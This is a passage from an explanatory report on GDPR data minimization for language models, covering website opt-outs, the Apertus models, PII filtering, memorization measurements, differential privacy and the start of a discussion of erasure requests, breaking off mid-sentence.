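Loss is an average over all the text in a test, so a small rise can mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or much worse predictions on one kind of text. Suppose that 1% of the test text is in Estonian, and that a filter happens to remove most of the Estonian training data. If the loss on Estonian rises by 0.25 and nothing else changes, the average rises by 0.0025, the same as when the developer removes a random tenth of all the training data. But the probability that the model gives to the correct Estonian token is now typically 22% lower. The same can happen to a field such as medicine, or to the dialect of a small community.

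Individual users can get worse predictions from either less data or more. In the four datasets that Shanmugam and colleagues studied, predictions got worse for about 20% of users as the system collected more data. The researchers attribute this partly to noisy measurements and partly to additional data that didn't represent those users. They also tested algorithms that reduce collection by choosing the most informative rating to request next. These collected fewer ratings overall, but took most of them from a small group of users and hardly any from the rest. Partly for this reason, the researchers recommend collecting ratings at random.

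Minimization can also shift the privacy risk from one group to another. Ganesh and colleagues warn that an algorithm looking for redundant data will tend to delete records that resemble the majority, because many others are similar. This would leave members of minorities more exposed. For the bank, this could mean deleting the records of thousands of salaried employees and keeping those of every one of the few self-employed immigrants.

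A developer can guard against this by drawing a separate learning curve for each language, subject or group that the purpose covers. This follows from Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires data to be adequate as well as limited. Shanmugam and colleagues note that adequacy can require more data, for example when a dataset contains too little about an underrepresented group to support sound conclusions. However, to draw a separate curve for each group, the developer has to know who belongs to it, and that information may itself be sensitive.

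### When the purpose is nearly everything

All of these methods begin with a purpose and a way to measure success. The narrower the purpose, the less data is necessary. CIPL describes a French case in which a pharmaceutical company wanted the medical records of all active patients at the centres taking part in a prostate cancer study. Most of these patients did not have prostate cancer, and the CNIL refused the request because the company did not need that much data for its stated purpose.

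A general chatbot's purpose is to help with almost anything a person can put into words, so nearly every web page serves that purpose a little. Even a page with a private phone number also contains some ordinary prose, and perhaps a shop's opening hours. The model's error may keep falling as data is added, for as long as anyone can pay for the training. If "necessary" only means that more data still helps, the test excludes almost nothing.

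CIPL, which is funded by its law firm and more than 85 member companies, sees this as a reason to apply the rule flexibly. It argues in a paper that developers cannot list all of a general-purpose model's useful functions beforehand, because some may become apparent only as the model matures. Developers also cannot always predict which data will matter. For example, old patient records may later turn out to contain patterns that help doctors detect a disease early. CIPL therefore wants a more flexible standard for pretraining than for later stages, and wants regulators to treat training a foundation model as a separate purpose from the applications that others build on it.

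The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, wants firmer limits. Its *Data Minimization as a Tool for AI Accountability* (2023) presents data minimization as a way to restrict what companies may collect and reuse. On this view, a company's own account of what its product needs is a poor standard, because the company profits from the data. The UK data protection authority's position is also hard to reconcile with CIPL's argument about unpredictable uses. CIPL reports that the authority says developers should not process more data just because it might be useful later.

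The necessity test is still useful even though, as CIPL rightly says, nobody can list every use of a chatbot in advance. In its own version of the test, CIPL asks developers to define how they will measure success, explain why less intrusive methods were insufficient, and show what happens to the results when they reduce the dataset. It also asks whether more data brings proportionate improvements or whether "returns flatten." A company that accepts this test has agreed to use a learning curve to help judge how much data it needs.

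For a general model, the developer can apply the test to one kind of data at a time. It can compare a model trained on text containing private phone numbers with one trained on the same text with invented numbers. It doesn't need to show that a chatbot requires 15 trillion tokens rather than 14. Developers already run similar experiments for their own reasons. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes one used for Apertus 1.5, a Swiss language model. The team tested each new source of text by substituting it for 30% of the data in the final phase of a small training run, and added it to the main dataset only if the results improved. Specialized sources, such as legal or medical text, had to improve results on tests of their field without noticeably harming results elsewhere.

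The team used this procedure to select good data, not to protect privacy, but an authority could ask for the same kind of record about personal data. Often the difference the data makes will be too small to detect. The developer may then say that the experiment was too small to show the benefit, and the authority may say that there is none. Under the GDPR, the developer has to demonstrate compliance, so an undetectable benefit should count against keeping the data. But a hundred kinds of data could each make no measurable difference alone and still matter a great deal together, so the developer should also be allowed to test them as a group.

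### Website opt-outs are not privacy law

The best measurements of how data limits affect a language model come from website opt-outs. Many websites have a robots.txt file, in which the owner tells particular crawlers which pages to avoid. Since 2023, a growing number of owners have used it to turn away AI companies' crawlers. EU copyright law also lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining, and a robots.txt file is one way to do so.

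Neither copyright nor a robots.txt file protects the people mentioned on a page. A newspaper's opt-out removes articles about thousands of people who never objected, while a phone number listed in an online directory that allows crawlers stays in the dataset regardless of what the person it belongs to wants. The EDPB lists respecting robots.txt files among the measures that can help a developer in the balancing test, but a developer who respects every one may still hold a vast amount of personal data.

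An opt-out removes whole websites from the training data, including some of the best-edited text on the web, while a developer can often deal with personal data by blanking out a few words. Opt-outs therefore probably remove more useful text than deleting phone numbers does, but probably less than a literal ban on sensitive data, which could take out every page that mentions somebody's illness.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of opt-outs on models. They took FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text selected for its educational value, and removed every site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, mostly from news, science and health sites. They trained one model on the full collection and one on the reduced version. Both models had 1.5 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens.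 Only the mixture of text differed, so the experiment complements the scaling law, which shows the effect of having less text of the same kind.

On ten standard tests of general knowledge and language, the model that respected opt-outs scored 42.8% on average and the other model 42.5%. Fan and colleagues conclude that respecting opt-outs barely reduces general knowledge. That seems right within limits, but the averages depend on unreliable tests. The opt-out model's whole advantage comes from WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers to each question, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without WinoGrande, the opt-out model would be slightly behind, at 41.1% against 41.4%. On another test with five options, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Models this small may perform too poorly for the tests to detect the effect of the missing data.

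The opt-out model did do worse on more specific tests, which covered facts from tables and lists, and false statements written to mislead language models. The clearest gap was in medicine, and it appeared only after much longer training. Fan and colleagues took a model that had already learned from 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on facts about public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter experiment, with 100 billion tokens in all, the first score did not improve and the second rose by only 0.6 points. Opt-outs may therefore reduce performance more as models get better, but the researchers leave this question open.

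When Fan and colleagues removed 1,158 news publishers altogether, another 4% of the tokens, the average barely moved, to 42.6%, and performance on recent and political facts did not fall. One reason is that other websites republish the news. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* article, and 0.267% still did after the removal of all the sites that had opted out.

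If three quarters of the matching documents survive the removal of the original source, developers have less reason to worry about the model losing abilities, but removing one directory may not do much to protect a phone number that several others have copied. Opt-outs did reduce what the model retained of the newspaper, but they also reduced its knowledge of the news. The opt-out model was worse at recognising how an article continued (48.6% against 50.6%) and at answering questions about the events in it (27.5% against 28.9%).

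### Apertus

Small experiments cannot show whether anyone can build a useful large model under such limits, but the Apertus family of language models provides partial evidence. It comes from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and all of its training data and code are open to inspection. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Both learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

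Most developers who respect robots.txt check it only when they crawl, so a site that objected in 2024 may still be in a dataset from 2019. The Apertus team applied opt-outs retroactively. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and collected their robots.txt files as of January 2025. If a site refused AI crawlers on that date, the team deleted its content from all crawls between 2013 and 2024. It kept sites without an accessible file. The filtering removed an estimated 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

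The loss did not shorten the training, since the web had enough other text to reach 15 trillion tokens. In tests of general language understanding, the smaller Apertus model averaged 65.8%, compared with 65.4% for Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and 64.0% for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, another fully open model. The larger Apertus model did less well for its size, scoring 65.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while an OLMo 2 model with fewer than half as many weights scored 71.9%.

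The missing data is only one possible cause of this result. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) too low for the larger model. They also removed toxic text and replaced email addresses and some other identifiers with markers, so the scores reflect all of these measures together.

Apertus 1.5, the successor from 2026, helps to separate the explanations. Xu and colleagues continued the training of both models under the same opt-out policy, with another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller one, and added images and sound. They compared the result, before any fine-tuning, with other models of similar size. The table gives average scores in percent:

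| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, mathematics and code | Multilingual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 (8 billion weights) | 66.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 (8 billion) | 66.6 | 43.5 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 61.9 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 40.5 |
| Marin (8 billion) | 67.1 | 42.9 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 68.6 | 42.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
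| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 69.6 | 60.1 | 71.9 | 48.3 |

The average for reasoning, mathematics and code rose by 19 points while the opt-outs stayed in force, so the opt-outs cannot have been the main reason for the first version's weak result. The gain more likely came from more training and a new mixture of data, with a larger share of mathematics and code towards the end. In factual knowledge, Apertus 1.5 is level with every model in the table except Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which is far ahead. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3.5 but not its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its lead comes from text that Apertus leaves out. OLMo 3 and Marin, which are fully open like Apertus, trail Qwen3.5 by a similar margin.

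These comparisons show that a public project can respect opt-outs, even retroactively, and keep up with other fully open models of the smaller size. The larger model does less well. Apertus 1.5 with 70 billion weights averages 58.3% in reasoning, mathematics and code, while OLMo 3 with 32 billion averages 67.5%. None of these comparisons is a controlled test, because the models differ in much more than their treatment of opt-outs.

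The 8% is small compared with the amount of text that developers discard for other reasons. For its main multilingual source, the Apertus 1.5 team kept only the 10% of documents that an automatic classifier rated highest in each of the 100 languages with the most text. A developer that discards 90% of documents to improve quality cannot easily claim that every page on the web is necessary. The comparison is limited because the sites that opt out include major publishers of news, science and medicine, whose pages a quality filter might well have kept.

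### What to do about silence

How much data a limit removes can depend almost entirely on how it treats people who have neither agreed nor refused. Xu and colleagues considered two rules for MINT-1T, a large public dataset of web pages with images. A strict rule would have kept only images from websites in their existing database of robots.txt files, discarding roughly 96% of the dataset. They instead applied the rule they already used for text, which removed only sites known to have refused, and lost roughly 2%.

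The difference comes from websites missing from the database, for which the team had no record either way. Data protection law raises a similar choice about how to treat silence. Under consent, silence counts as a no, which would rule out most web text about people. It doesn't count as a no under legitimate interest, and few people object to a use they have never heard of. An estimate of what is lost by "respecting people's wishes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule it assumes.

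Some datasets lack the information needed to apply opt-outs. The Apertus team could not apply opt-outs by website when a dataset recorded only the address of the service that hosted an image, and not the page on which it appeared. Anyone who wanted to find the person behind an old piece of web text and ask for permission would face the same problem.

There is also some evidence of how the GDPR affected predictions, though not those of language models. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) examines a company that tracks consumers across travel websites and predicts what they will buy. After the GDPR took effect, the company could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers, because some now refused consent, but its predictions did not become significantly worse. The remaining consumers were easier to follow over time, apparently because many people who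 used to delete their cookies, which made one person look like several, now refused consent instead. The company could not tell how well its predictions would have fitted the people who refused.

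## Keeping personal details out of a model before and during training

A developer who cannot justify having private phone numbers in the training data must find them, unmarked, among billions of pages. Developers usually leave out some sources first, then filter the text, replace what the filter finds, remove duplicates and, in rare cases, limit how much the model can learn from any one passage. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping list the first four steps. The last step, differential privacy, appears in the board's 2024 opinion on AI models.

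The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and had not posted a newer version on its website by mid-November. Developers may have to wait until the summer of 2027 for the final version, since the board took a year to turn another consultation draft into the final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that the final version will keep the draft's structure, with some small but important changes.

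### Choosing sources

The EDPB wants developers to start limiting personal data before they collect anything. They should consider using synthetic data, write precise collection criteria, and skip sites that by their nature hold data the model does not need, such as social networks used mainly by minors. In its draft, the EDPB also suggests excluding online directories of names, addresses and phone numbers. Anyone can read these directories, but the people listed may not realise it. Excluding them may be the most useful way to keep private phone numbers out of a model, because it removes many numbers and very little prose.

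Another suggestion is an opt-out list that lets people object before scraping starts. To use it, they have to identify themselves on the websites concerned, so the developer ends up with a new file of personal data about people who wanted to be left out.

Two of the board's examples show how much these choices matter in the balancing test. A company that builds a voice generator from public voice recordings without any safeguards cannot rely on legitimate interest. A developer of a text model will generally pass the test if it uses only freely accessible text that people have manifestly made public themselves, respects copyright opt-outs, limits memorization and names its sources. Few web crawls would meet these conditions, because much of the text about people on the web was written by someone else.

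A model cannot memorize a page that was left out of its training data, but other sites may carry the same details, as Fan and colleagues found with republished news articles. The developer therefore still has to search the remaining text for those details.

### Pattern filters and classifiers

The filters that use the least compute detect personal data by its format. An email address has an @ sign between two strings of characters, and a US phone number has ten digits in a few standard arrangements. These filters are fast enough to run over a whole pretraining dataset, and the EDPB recommends them for phone and social security numbers.

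Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, built a set of these filters and ran it on the Pile, a public dataset of 383 billion tokens. They added rules to the patterns, for instance to discard numbers that appear near the word "ISBN" or have an area code that doesn't exist. Then they checked 250 hits of each type by hand and used the share of correct ones to estimate the totals:

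| Type of detail | Hits in the Pile | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
| US phone numbers without country code | 1.28 million | 0.28 million |

Nearly four in five of the strings the filters flagged as phone numbers were something else. One example is 2147483647, a common programming constant that begins with 214, the area code for Dallas. A developer who blanks out every flagged string therefore also damages some harmless technical text. Subramani and colleagues looked only at flagged strings, so their check doesn't measure how many real personal details the filters missed.

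A classifier filter is a small model that also uses the surrounding words, so it can find details with no fixed format, such as names and street addresses. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 1.5 billion weights, of which it uses only 50 million for each token. It marks eight categories of personal details and secrets such as passwords. Subramani and colleagues ruled out an older model-based tool as far too slow for pretraining data, but OpenAI presents its filter as suited to high-volume work. De Bourcy and colleagues call the filter a component for data minimization and say it does not guarantee anonymization or legal compliance.

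According to Ben, who writes for the software vendor Grepture, the OpenAI filter found 98.04% of the personal details in a public benchmark. Results like this depend heavily on the test. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares several recent classifiers, each set to a false-alarm rate of at most 0.25% on a collection of chatbot conversations. Nvidia's filter caught 99.8% of the credit card numbers in one dataset and 70.7% in another. The paper's own filter caught 94.9% of driver's licence numbers under the paper's new labelling rules, but 59.8% under the dataset's original labels. An authority told that a filter catches 99% of personal details should ask which types of detail were tested, in what kind of text, and who decided what counted as a personal detail.

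### What a 99% filter leaves behind

If a dataset contains 100 million email addresses and the filter catches 99% of them, one million remain. The number the model might reproduce depends on how often models memorize such details, which Subramani and colleagues also measured.

The researchers had identified 483 genuine personal details in the Pile by checking them by hand. The Pythia models, a family of open models in several sizes, were trained on the same dataset. For each detail, the researchers gave a model up to 80 tokens of the text immediately before it in the original document, then had the model continue with the most probable token at each step. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

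The largest model reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses, a higher share than for any other type of personal detail, and the smallest reproduced 2.3%. The largest model reproduced a much smaller share of the phone numbers, but the published percentages work out to 6 of 142, too few for a firm estimate. An email address often contains a name and a familiar domain, while the digits of a phone number can't be worked out from the rest of the text.

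A third estimate comes from Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, who ran a similar test in 32 languages on a multilingual model with 13 billion weights. It reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Applied to the million addresses that the filter missed, the three rates give very different results:

| Model tested | Email addresses reproduced | Out of 1 million missed |
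|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 19.6% | about 196,000 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 2.3% | about 23,000 |
| Multilingual model, 13 billion weights | 1.1% | about 11,000 |

Without the filter, each figure would be a hundred times higher. If the filter caught 98% instead of 99%, each would double. The calculation assumes that models memorize the missed addresses as easily as the rest, and that someone prompts the model with the exact words that preceded each one. Few outsiders have those words unless the training data is public.

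Luo and colleagues think that even their low figure overstates memorization. They scored each prompt from 0 to 1 by how much of the answer it revealed. Prompts that led to a correct email address averaged 0.90, and the others averaged 0.50. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When they counted only prompts with little overlap with the answer, almost no correct answers remained in any language.

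If a model can work out an employee's email address from her name and her company's domain, deleting the address from the training data will not stop it. A filter may therefore protect fewer addresses than the table suggests, and the risk it was meant to reduce may also be smaller.

There is also evidence that such tests miss details a model has memorized. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a more elaborate attack on fine-tuned models sometimes recovered more than ten times as many distinct details as prompting with the exact preceding text. The paper therefore treats the simpler test's result as a lower bound on memorization.

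Even 11,000 addresses would be too many for the model to pass the EDPB's anonymity test. But a filter reduces the number of people exposed, which counts in the developer's favour in the balancing test.

### Placeholders and invented details

Once a filter has found a personal detail, the developer can delete the passage, replace the detail with a placeholder such as "[email]", or replace it with an invented one. The Apertus team used placeholders, and the EDPB lists both kinds of replacement as options. With either, the model still learns where an email address belongs in a letter.

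Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared these methods in fine-tuning. They generated 5,000 fictional patient records and added 100 more, each listing an invented drug, such as "Mabsartinib". A model that predicted such a name in the right place must have learned it from the records. They prepared the records in several ways, fine-tuned two open-weight models on each version and measured how readily the models produced the invented names.

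Using OpenAI's filter to replace names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders gave little protection. The models learned the drugs about as well as from untouched records, because a drug is not an identifier and the filter left it in. This is a hard test for the filter, since without the patient's name the model may reveal that somebody took Mabsartinib but not who. But a rare drug or disease can be enough to identify a patient, especially in a small town.

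Rewriting the records worked better. Zhao and colleagues had a language model replace anything in each record unusual enough to single out the patient with a plausible fictional detail. The patient got a new name, and Mabsartinib became imatinib, a real and common cancer drug. Models fine-tuned on the rewritten records revealed much less about the invented drugs and predicted new medical records nearly as well as models trained on the originals. Stronger rewriting models generally protected privacy better.

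The method has no mathematical guarantee, and another model has to process every record first, which is affordable for a hospital's files but very expensive for trillions of tokens. The method also adds false statements to the training data. A fictional address is harmless, but a fictional prescription could do harm if the model is meant to learn which drugs patients with a certain disease receive.

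### Removing duplicates

Developers remove duplicate documents mainly to save computing time and improve quality. The EDPB also lists deduplication as a way to limit memorization. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that found models were more likely to reproduce a text the more often it occurred in training, and that removing duplicates substantially reduced the risk of extraction. In their own experiment, records that appeared up to 64 times generally leaked more than those that appeared once.

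Exact copies are easy to remove, but research that Zhao and colleagues summarize found that approximate copies also cause memorization. Five directories may list the same phone number in five different layouts, and a program that compares whole pages will keep all five. Deduplication also won't remove the celebrity's birthday, which appears on thousands of otherwise different pages. Even a detail that occurs only once can leak, as the next experiment shows.

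### When removing one person's details exposes another's

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied how adding some people's personal details to a dataset, or removing them, affects everyone else. They inserted real email addresses from the published archive of the failed energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on that text. They tested for leaks by prompting the model with 25,000 short snippets from the web and searching its continuations for the addresses. They repeated parts of the work with newer models from Meta and Google.

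The first finding is that some addresses leaked only after the model had trained on similar ones, not just after it had trained on the addresses themselves. In some settings, these late leaks made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses. They happened mostly because the addresses shared fragments, such as a first name, with later training text. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 late leaks, removed the later training text that overlapped with the names in them, and trained again. All but 10 of the addresses stopped leaking. A privacy test run straight after pretraining can therefore miss details that the model will leak after fine-tuning.

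The second finding is that adding more people's details to the training data increases the risk to people already in it. The researchers trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on 20% and so on. With one common method of choosing the next word, the model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57 and the one trained on all of them leaked 283. Leaks from the original 10% also rose about 7.5-fold.

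The third finding poses the biggest problem for the law. Borkar and colleagues removed from the data every address that the model had leaked, then fine-tuned the original model again. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it leaked others that had not leaked before. The researchers deleted those too, and needed four rounds before the same prompts produced no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, they retrained five models on the unchanged data, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models retrained after a deletion.

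The newly exposed addresses had been close to leaking from the start, since the first model already assigned them a higher probability than addresses that never appeared. One person's successful opt-out may therefore cause the model to leak someone else's address, and the person whose address leaks won't be told. The GDPR gives each individual a right over their own data but has no procedure for this side effect.

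These were small fine-tuning runs with only email addresses, so the numbers will not carry over to pretraining. The second and third findings still suggest that developers should remove a whole category of data at once rather than delete individuals one by one, because fewer addresses in the data meant fewer leaks overall. After each deletion, developers should also test for leaks about everyone who remains.

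### Differential privacy

All the measures so far depend on finding the personal data. Differential privacy does not. It limits how much any one record can influence the finished model, whatever the record contains. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one record. Training has differential privacy if, for every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

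The number ε (epsilon) limits how much any one record can influence the model. Larger values allow more influence and so weaken the guarantee. The small number δ (delta) allows for a slight chance that this limit fails. If both were zero, no record would make any difference, and the model could learn nothing from the data.

To do this, the training program calculates separately how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a maximum size, adds the changes together and mixes in random noise. The model can still learn patterns that many records share, but it mostly doesn't learn details found in only one.

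*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights, which was the largest open-weight model trained entirely with differential privacy when it appeared. Researchers were still using it as their test case in September 2026. Its privacy guarantee has ε = 2 and δ of about 1 in 10 billion, with each sequence of 1,024 tokens counted as one record.

Suppose the private phone number appears in one such sequence, and S is the set of models that complete the directory entry correctly. If all ten-digit numbers are equally likely, a model trained without that sequence has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing the number correctly. Since e² is about 7.4, training with the sequence can raise that chance to at most 8.5 in 10 billion, which is very strong protection.

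But the guarantee applies to one sequence, not to one person, and it weakens quickly when a sequence is repeated. Google's sampling could put the same document into the training data up to seven times. The limit is about 1 in 7,000 for seven copies, and for twelve the formula gives no limit at all. These are worst cases, and the actual risk is probably much lower. When Google's researchers prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages, they found no exact or approximate memorization, while every earlier or later Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

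The cost is considerable. *VaultGemma* gives these scores, in percent, beside those of Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which is slightly larger:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
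| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | no score |

Google's researchers estimated that the model was roughly five years behind ordinary models. Training also took a lot of compute for a model of its size. Based on the published settings, it processed about 53 trillion tokens, around four times the size of its dataset, because training needs very large batches to reduce the effect of the noise.

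Knowledge of facts suffers most, and the model still makes claims about what it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it. VaultGemma and Gemma 3 differ in more than privacy, but Gemma 2, which learned from the same mixture of data as VaultGemma and has about twice as many weights, also scored much higher, at 50.3%.

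Ramesh and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to find out how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it. Without differential privacy, the pretrained version learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a weak privacy guarantee, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 or below, even 60 were not enough. The thresholds would be different for a dataset as large as VaultGemma's, where the noise matters less, but the pattern explains the trivia scores.

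Differential privacy is an imperfect way to minimize personal data because it keeps a model from learning rare information, whether or not that information is personal. The model doesn't learn a private phone number but still learns a celebrity's birthday, which is roughly what the law requires. But it also doesn't learn a rare drug interaction that only three papers describe. If a doctor asks about the drug, the model may invent an interaction, which is a safety problem.

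Some developers apply differential privacy only in fine-tuning, which takes less computation. Ramesh and colleagues found that this left the knowledge from pretraining largely intact, but at ε = 8 their model learned nothing measurable from new articles about AI. *VaultGemma* points out that this approach also doesn't remove anything the model memorized in pretraining. It therefore makes more sense for a hospital adapting a public model to its own patients' records than for a developer trying to protect personal details in web-crawled pretraining data.

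### Sensitive data that slips through

Some data in special categories will get through every filter. For example, a relative's blog post about a patient's illness has no distinctive format to detect, and the site may be an ordinary family blog that no exclusion list would cover. If the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on mixed datasets applied in full, one such post could make the entire crawl unlawful.

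In 2019, the court held in *GC and Others* that the ban on using sensitive data applies to a search engine only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant after a person had asked for a link to be removed. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to a developer that meets four conditions. The scraping must resemble what a search engine does. The developer must not have intended to collect sensitive data. It must be difficult or impossible to tell beforehand whether the text contains any. And the developer must do what it can to prevent the data from spreading.

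The last condition requires the developer to filter sources before collection, delete sensitive data from the dataset as soon as anyone identifies it, test whether attackers can extract such data from the model, and filter and keep monitoring the model's outputs. If a person plausibly reports that the dataset contains their diagnosis, the developer should delete that record. In the longer term, the board wants developers to consider machine unlearning.

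The comparison with a search engine is imperfect, because Google can drop a link within minutes, whereas the EDPB says personal data is hard to delete from a model after training. The board leaves the question of whether the two activities are similar enough to case-by-case analysis, so a developer cannot be sure in advance that the exception will apply. The Council's October text for the GDPR reform would remove that doubt by writing a similar exception into the law.

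### What stays in the model

Filtering identifiers out of training data should have almost no effect on a model's general ability. All the identifiers that Subramani and colleagues detected in the Pile, including false positives, make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, assuming ten tokens each. A model trained on the filtered data will still learn to write an email. It will also still learn dangerous knowledge, because removing that requires filters that target dangerous subjects.

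Facts about well-known people also remain in the training data. A developer could blank out every name and date of birth, but a simple filter would treat the prime minister and a private citizen alike, and the model would miss much of the information about politics and recent history. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide before training which of millions of names belong to public figures.

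Inference is harder still to prevent. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred personal attributes from context, in text with no direct identifiers. Someone who mentions a tram line, a school holiday and a football club has probably revealed which city they live in. The EDPB warns that a model might identify people who wrote anonymously, especially if it can search the web. In that case, the model produces the personal data during use, from general knowledge that no filter for personal details would have removed.

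## Carrying out an erasure request on a trained model

Suppose the owner of the private phone number finds that a chatbot gives it to anyone who asks, and demands that the developer erase it. Under the GDPR, the developer normally has a month to respond and can extend that by two more. Search engines have dealt with such demands since 2014. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 requests a month to Google, 84% of them from private individuals. The person sends Google the address of a web page, and Google stops showing that page in searches for the person's name.

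Nobody can locate a person's home address inside a language model. To carry out an erasure request, the developer has to find out what the model has learned about the person, delete that person's information from the training data, and then decide what to do about the model.

### Finding out what the model has learned

Asking the chatbot for the number is an unreliable test. Staufer instead measures how probable the model finds a true statement about someone compared with false ones. Staufer's dataset, WikiMem, covers 243 kinds of fact, such as occupation and place of birth. For each kind, it has test sentences with gaps for the name and the fact, and 100 values that belong to other people. To test whether a model knows that Jane Doe comes from Lyon, a program puts Lyon and then each of 100 other birthplaces into the same sentence, and scores each one:

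score(Jane, Lyon) = [NLL(this person, Lyon) − NLL(Jane, Lyon)] − average over similar names of [NLL(this person, Lyon) − NLL(similar name, Lyon)]

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, falls as the model assigns a sentence a higher probability. The first bracket measures how much it falls when the sentence names Jane instead of "this person", so a large city doesn't score high merely because many people come from there. The second bracket subtracts the same effect for names that only look like Jane's, such as "Enaj Doe". Otherwise the model could score high by guessing that somebody with a French name comes from France. If naming Jane lowers the NLL by 6 and the similar names lower it by 2 on average, Lyon scores 4. The model counts as having memorized the birthplace if Lyon scores higher than all 100 alternatives.

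Staufer tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, on five facts about each of 200 people, half of whom were well known online. Under a strict rule, a fact counted as memorized only if the true version ranked first in all eleven wordings of the sentence. By that rule, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorized 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. When one wording was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%.

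The lenient rule is closer to the legal test, since a curious user can try as many wordings as they like. But it also counts lucky guesses. A model that ranked the 101 candidates at random would put the right one first at least once in eleven independent attempts about 10% of the time. Some of the facts are also easy to infer from each other, such as a person's language and citizenship.

A developer could run the same test for the owner of the phone number, using the real number and 100 invented ones. The owner would have to supply the number, and the test would find only facts that somebody thought to check. Even the lesser-known people in Staufer's test had entries in Wikidata, the public database behind it. Most people who ask for erasure probably don't, so the rate for them may be much lower than 22.4%.

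### Deleting the training records

In the training dataset, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. The phone number may appear in several formats, on pages that spell its owner's name differently or omit it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person who wants their photographs removed from an image generator's training data. The developer could delete only the portraits, or also the family photos, or even every street scene in which the person walks past in the background. Each broader deletion removes more material about other people.

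A chatbot also stores personal details outside the dataset and the weights, in saved conversations and in notes about the user. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows that current products delete these details poorly. ChatGPT repeated a fact right after being asked to forget it. Microsoft's Copilot referred to a fact the user had removed from its saved memories, because the original chat still contained it. In Google's Gemini, the user deleted every message that mentioned Paris, but the remaining answers still revealed where the user lived.

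Ohrimenko proposes recording which earlier messages were in the model's context when it generated each answer, and deleting all the answers that depended on the unwanted message. This works because chat histories, unlike weights, are stored as ordinary text.

### Retraining from scratch

The most thorough way to change the model is to train a new one without the person's records. Researchers treat this as the standard against which they judge everything else. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning this way:

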